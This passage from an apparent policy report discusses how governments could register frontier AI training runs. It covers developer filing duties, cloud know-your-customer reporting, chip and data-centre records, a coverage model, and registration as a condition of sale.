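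Enforcement is harder against foreign developers. Eden (2026), in *New Yorks Raise Act A Critical Assessment*, argues that if New Yorkers can use a Chinese model whose developer has no US presence, the attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect a penalty. Eden was writing about the text before the March amendments, but the new filing duty depends on the same kind of penalty. If a company such as Alibaba were missing from the list, outsiders couldn't tell whether its models were below the threshold, it didn't consider itself covered, or it had decided to ignore New York.

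### Rules in other states and in Washington

According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, California and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting by frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, was the model for New York's amendments but has no equivalent of section 1428. Large developers there must publish a framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, so California can learn who many of the developers are without keeping a formal register. But it can't infer much when a developer sends nothing, because the law may not cover that developer.

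The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. Chip Dispatch's short summary of it doesn't mention registration. Officials would learn more about a developer from an audit than from New York's form, but audits don't help them find a developer that never arranges one.

The federal government once required reports on the training runs themselves. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered models that companies were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

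The order had no revenue test and applied to planned runs, so it would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which New York leaves out. It still relied on developers to report their own runs. The reports were confidential, so coverage cannot be worked out from public records.

Federal policy now threatens the state registers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. In Congress, the Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A coalition of state lawmakers opposes the bill because they expect it to override state AI laws, according to StateScoop. In November it was still a discussion draft.

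A successful lawsuit or a federal law could remove the duty to file before New York has a meaningful measure of its register's coverage. The US register of company owners lost much of its value as evidence when a court suspended it four weeks before the main deadline. New York's register is less exposed to a last-minute suspension because a dozen large developers can file in an afternoon, without a final rush. But without the duty to file, companies that had already filed could stop renewing, and the state couldn't penalize them.

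## Filling a registry from the records of compute providers

New York and the EU both depend on developers to file. To enter training runs on a register automatically, an authority would need reports from someone else, most obviously compute providers, which already record who uses their chips and for how long.

### What outside records can show

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it can't show |
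|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer records | Compute providers | The customer, the number of chips and the hours of use | Runs on a developer's own chips |
| Chip sales | Chip makers and dealers | Who has bought enough chips for a large run | What the buyer does with them |
| Data-centre permits | Planning authorities | The site, its size and usually its owner | Who uses the computers inside |
| Electricity use | Power companies | How hard a site is working, and when | Whether the work is AI training |

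Chip sales would be fairly easy to track because few companies make the parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. But a buyer may use its chips for years, and for dozens of training runs or none. Officials could therefore use sales records to identify which companies to ask about training runs, but they couldn't fill in a register of runs from those records alone.

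Permits and electricity records have a similar weakness. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. Asking data-centre operators to fill the gaps may not help much, since only about a third of those in Europe reported in the first round of the EU database.

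Of the four types of record, only cloud records link a named customer to an amount of computing over a particular period. A developer that wanted to stay off the register could still try to keep its work from standing out in any of the four, which could lower the register's coverage.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. The government would set a threshold in total operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and track the total. Before a customer reached the threshold, the provider would check the customer's company registration, directors and owners,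 and ask what the computing was for.

This scheme wouldn't fill a register, because providers would keep most of the information and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies under US sanctions. Automatic inclusion would require them to report every customer above the threshold.

An authority can use billing records to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above New York's threshold of 10^26. At 40 percent of that speed, which is more realistic, they would perform 6.9 × 10^25. If the customer spent a quarter of the time on other work, 5.2 × 10^25 of those operations would be for training. The authority could safely presume that this customer had passed the EU's threshold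 of 10^25, but not New York's.

Providers can also learn something about what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's code or data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could probably use technical data they can already access to tell large training runs from everyday use of finished models. For example, a large training run typically needs many thousands of chips on a very fast network. Ansari cites a test in which software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to mislead it.

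Even 95 percent accuracy could produce many wrongful entries. Suppose that 200 customers use enough chips to pass the threshold, but only 20 of them are training large models. If the software misclassifies 5 percent of each group, it will correctly flag 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 180. About a third of the entries would be wrongful, so the authority would need a good rebuttal procedure.

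A developer may also rent from several providers for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic, for example, has worked with both Amazon and Google. If each provider supplied half the compute for a run, neither might see enough to report it. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could share information, but warn that US competition law may restrict this. An authority could instead add up the providers' reports, as Ecuador's tax authority did with lists of purchases. Providers would then have to report compute use well below the legal threshold.

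Cloud records could give early notice of training runs. Egan and Heim write that large customers often agree on the total amount of computing when they sign the contract, so a provider could report the contract before the run began.

Providers might not report reliably without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US banks had to report certain transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce the duty until 1985 and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. A cloud company has more reason to leave something out than a midwife reporting a birth, because it may not want to annoy a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

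### The US cloud rule and its fate

The US government came close to requiring such reports. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to tell the department when they knew that a contract could allow a foreign customer to train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Each report would have named the customer and disclosed the training run. American companies would have had to collect the same information from foreign firms that resold their services.

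The proposal would have required third-party reporting only for foreign customers, so an American laboratory renting chips from an American cloud company would never have appeared in the reports. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the reporting duty to domestic customers above a frontier threshold.

In September 2024 the department proposed a separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required developers to report every quarter on models above 10^26 operations, and companies with very large computing clusters to report those too, including their plans for the next six months. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations a second, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). At full speed,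 such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The rule would have covered developers with their own chips, but it relied on self-reporting.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs in both proposals. The identity checks in the cloud rule could have gone ahead separately, because they came from an earlier order of January 2021. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archive entry with text collected in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not finalised.

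The states haven't filled the gap in rules for compute providers. California's SB 1047 would have put duties on them, but it failed, and the later California and New York laws cover only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Since 19 November 2026, American export rules have given data centres a new reason to know their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such companies from getting round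 chip restrictions by renting computers elsewhere.

To comply with this rule, exporters and data centres will have to find out who rents large numbers of chips and who owns those customers. The rule doesn't create a register of training runs, but a later reporting duty could use the same checks and would cost less as a result.

### Objections on cost, secrecy and privacy

American business groups strongly opposed the January 2024 proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the department that customer checks are costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against abuse on a large scale. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the scope too broad and saw little evidence that the rule would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that the rule could divert staff from finding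 real cyberattacks.

The cost objection is much weaker for a register of training runs than for the proposed rule. The rule would have applied to foreign customers' accounts of any size unless a provider obtained an exemption, while a register needs only the few customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Financial companies are a poor guide to the likely cost because they have to check vast numbers of customers and payments. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that these companies spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022.

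The objection that the checks won't work is harder to answer. Some commenters on an earlier version of the cloud rule said that skilled attackers would simply avoid identification. A frontier developer can't avoid it as easily, because it must sign and pay for a large contract. Even so, a provider may struggle to find out who is behind an unfamiliar company. Egan and Heim noted that the US register of company owners was meant to make this easier, but the government has since exempted American companies from it.

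Developers may also worry about secrecy. The provider already knows how many chips a customer has used, so reporting that number would reveal it only to the government, unless the report leaked. Analysing the type of work is more sensitive, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves and would be studying their competitors' computing. To avoid this, providers could report only customers' names and chip-hours, and the authority could ask the customers what they used the chips for.

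Egan and Heim's main reply to privacy concerns is that providers wouldn't need to see a customer's data or code. This is a good answer for a register that records only a name and a compute total. It wouldn't be enough for the fuller entries that McKernon and colleagues want, because providers can't confirm what data a developer used, or whether it ran a safety test, without much closer access. Egan and Heim's list of possible checks also includes the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners, which a register of developers could leave out.

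Several people who commented on the earlier version also expected restrictions on foreign accounts to push customers towards cloud companies in other countries. That would reduce the register's coverage as well as domestic providers' sales. One country can't prevent this alone, so Egan and Heim recommend common international standards, which would take much longer to arrange than a domestic rule.

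### Checking declared and undeclared runs

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) considered how the EU could check what developers tell it. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

For runs that a developer has declared, officials could compare two estimates of the compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the study treats only a gap of more than ten times as evidence that something is wrong. That test is too crude for models near the threshold. An honest estimate might put a model that took 1.8 × 10^25 operations at 0.9 × 10^25, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

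Both estimates also rely on the developer's own information. Cloud records would provide an independent check, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or have to apply its law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove they have complied. This would work well for rebuttals, since a developer that wanted to get off the list would have a reason to produce the records, but it would not help find a developer that had never come forward.

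To find undeclared runs, the study suggests customer checks like those Egan and Heim propose, together with a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Officials could build the map from company announcements, mandatory disclosures and reports of large chip sales. They could also use satellite images and energy data, but these methods are intrusive, so the study suggests using them mainly for high-risk companies that officials already suspect of persistent fraud.

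The study is fairly optimistic about the map, because few companies have enough chips for a run above the threshold and most clusters are in a few places. But the map would show only who could train a large model, so officials would still need regular declarations from the companies on it.

### Developers that own their chips

The comparison with tax reporting fails when a developer trains on its own chips, because the developer is then the only source for what the authority wants to know, as Danes are when nobody else reports their income. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A tenth of them, working at 40 percent of their rated speed, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks without any outside company billing Meta for it.

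It isn't always clear whether a developer owns or rents its computing power. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. Google and Meta had their own data centres, while OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A partner that has invested in a developer can still report the developer's computing use, but it is less independent than an ordinary supplier because it may also benefit if the developer avoids regulation.

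Available chip counts don't show how much frontier training takes place on rented chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But a chip that Microsoft owns could be used to train Microsoft's own model, train a partner's model, or run a model that answers questions for a bank. Epoch AI has also identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips, though it used only public sources and looked only for large sites.

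The law could treat a developer's own data-centre division as a compute provider. Egan and Heim left this possibility open, and Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, which amounts to a duty to apply for registration. The arrangement might still help a little, because the staff who run the data centre keep their own records and more people would know if the company failed to report.

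Chip sellers could report on some of these developers. If sellers had to report large orders, an authority could automatically list every company with enough chips for a frontier run and then demand a declaration from each. This would miss the chips that Google designs itself instead of buying from a company such as Nvidia. The manufacturer could report those, but it may be in another country.

Better evidence might eventually come from the chips themselves. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. Others have proposed chips that count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become common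 enough, so a register that starts in the next few years can't depend on them.

### How much coverage automatic entry could add

A simple model shows when automatic inclusion would do better than a duty to apply. Let *s* be the share of training runs that developers file under the duty alone. If the authority also enters runs automatically, let *q* be the share that outside sources can see, and *w* the share of those that it wrongly removes after a rebuttal. Developers file a share *t* of the runs that outside sources can't see. Coverage is then

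*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*t*.

Nobody has measured these values for AI developers, so the ones below are invented. Suppose developers file 70 percent of runs under the duty alone, and the authority wrongly removes 5 percent of the runs it enters automatically.

| Runs that outside sources see (*q*) | Filing rate for the rest (*t*) | Coverage with automatic entry | Change from the duty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
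| 64% | 70% | 86% | +16 points |
| 64% | 50% | 79% | +9 points |
| 38% | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| 38% | 50% | 67% | −3 points |

The value of *q* would be 64 percent if, for example, 80 percent of runs used rented chips and officials recognised 80 percent of those. If just under half of runs used rented chips and officials recognised the same proportion of them, *q* would fall to about 38 percent.

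In the last row, automatic inclusion lowers coverage. This could happen if developers stopped filing because they assumed the authority already had their details, or if legislators weakened the duty to file because they thought it was no longer necessary. If developers filed for 50 percent of the runs not entered automatically, outside sources would have to cover at least 44 percent of all runs to match the coverage of the duty alone. If developers stopped filing entirely, that figure would rise to 74 percent. An authority that introduces automatic entry should therefore keep the duty to file and continue to enforce it.

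The result also depends on which companies are missing from the outside records. Companies with their own huge clusters are mostly well known, so they may file more often than average. Suppose that *q* is 38 percent and developers file 90 percent of the runs that outside sources can't see. If the overall filing rate is 70 percent, they must file only 37 percent of the rest. Automatic entry would then raise coverage to 92 percent, because cloud records would reveal most of the runs that developers had failed to file.

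The opposite could also be true. If *q* is 64 percent but developers already file 90 percent of the runs that cloud companies can see, they must be filing only 34 percent of the others. Automatic entry would raise coverage by just 3 points, to 73 percent. Before building such a system, a government should find out whether the developers missing from its register rent their chips.

The authority could instead use outside records only to identify developers, then write to them and demand that they file. If 97.8 percent filed, which is the compliance rate among British employers, coverage in the first row of the table would be 88 percent instead of 86. A letter has the advantage of making the developer supply the details itself, but automatic entry works even if the developer ignores the letter.

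The model counts runs, but officials compiling a register of developers would need to detect only one run by each company. This makes it easier to register a developer that sometimes rents chips, but not one that always uses its own. The model also leaves out wrongful entries, which could be numerous if officials rely on software to recognise training.

### Registration as a condition of sale

Governments can also make registration a condition of something developers want. This works even if a developer owns its chips, because nobody has to observe the training run. McKernon and colleagues would make this their main method of enforcement, ahead of fines on developers. Under their proposal, businesses that use a large AI model would have to check that it was registered, and could be fined if they didn't.

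Their proposal includes a searchable public list, with an identifying number for each model and a digital certificate that customers could verify. They compare it with E-Verify, the US system employers use to check that new employees may work in the country, and with American pharmacies' duty to check that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor. They would delay the duty on customers for 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give businesses time to learn about it. They expect it to work best on companies that build AI into products such as phones and search engines, since prosecuting ordinary users would be a poor use of public money.

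In China, companies must already file a generative AI service with the government if they offer it to the public and it could influence public opinion. A US bill would require developers to enter frontier models on a public register before selling them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

If such a condition raised the filing rate to 90 percent for all runs, automatic entry would increase coverage only from 90 to 93 percent, given the first row's other values. For models that developers intend to sell, a ban on unregistered ones could therefore achieve most of what a reporting system for cloud companies would, probably at lower cost to the government.

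A condition of sale does not affect a model that a company keeps for its own use, and it may cover other models only when they are ready for release, months after training began. Belfield's proposal to make access to advanced chips conditional on oversight would apply earlier and also cover internal models. A chip seller could check the register before delivering a large order, much as an employer uses E-Verify before someone starts work. But a rule for new orders would give the government no control over the millions of chips that developers and cloud companies already have until those chips needed replacing.
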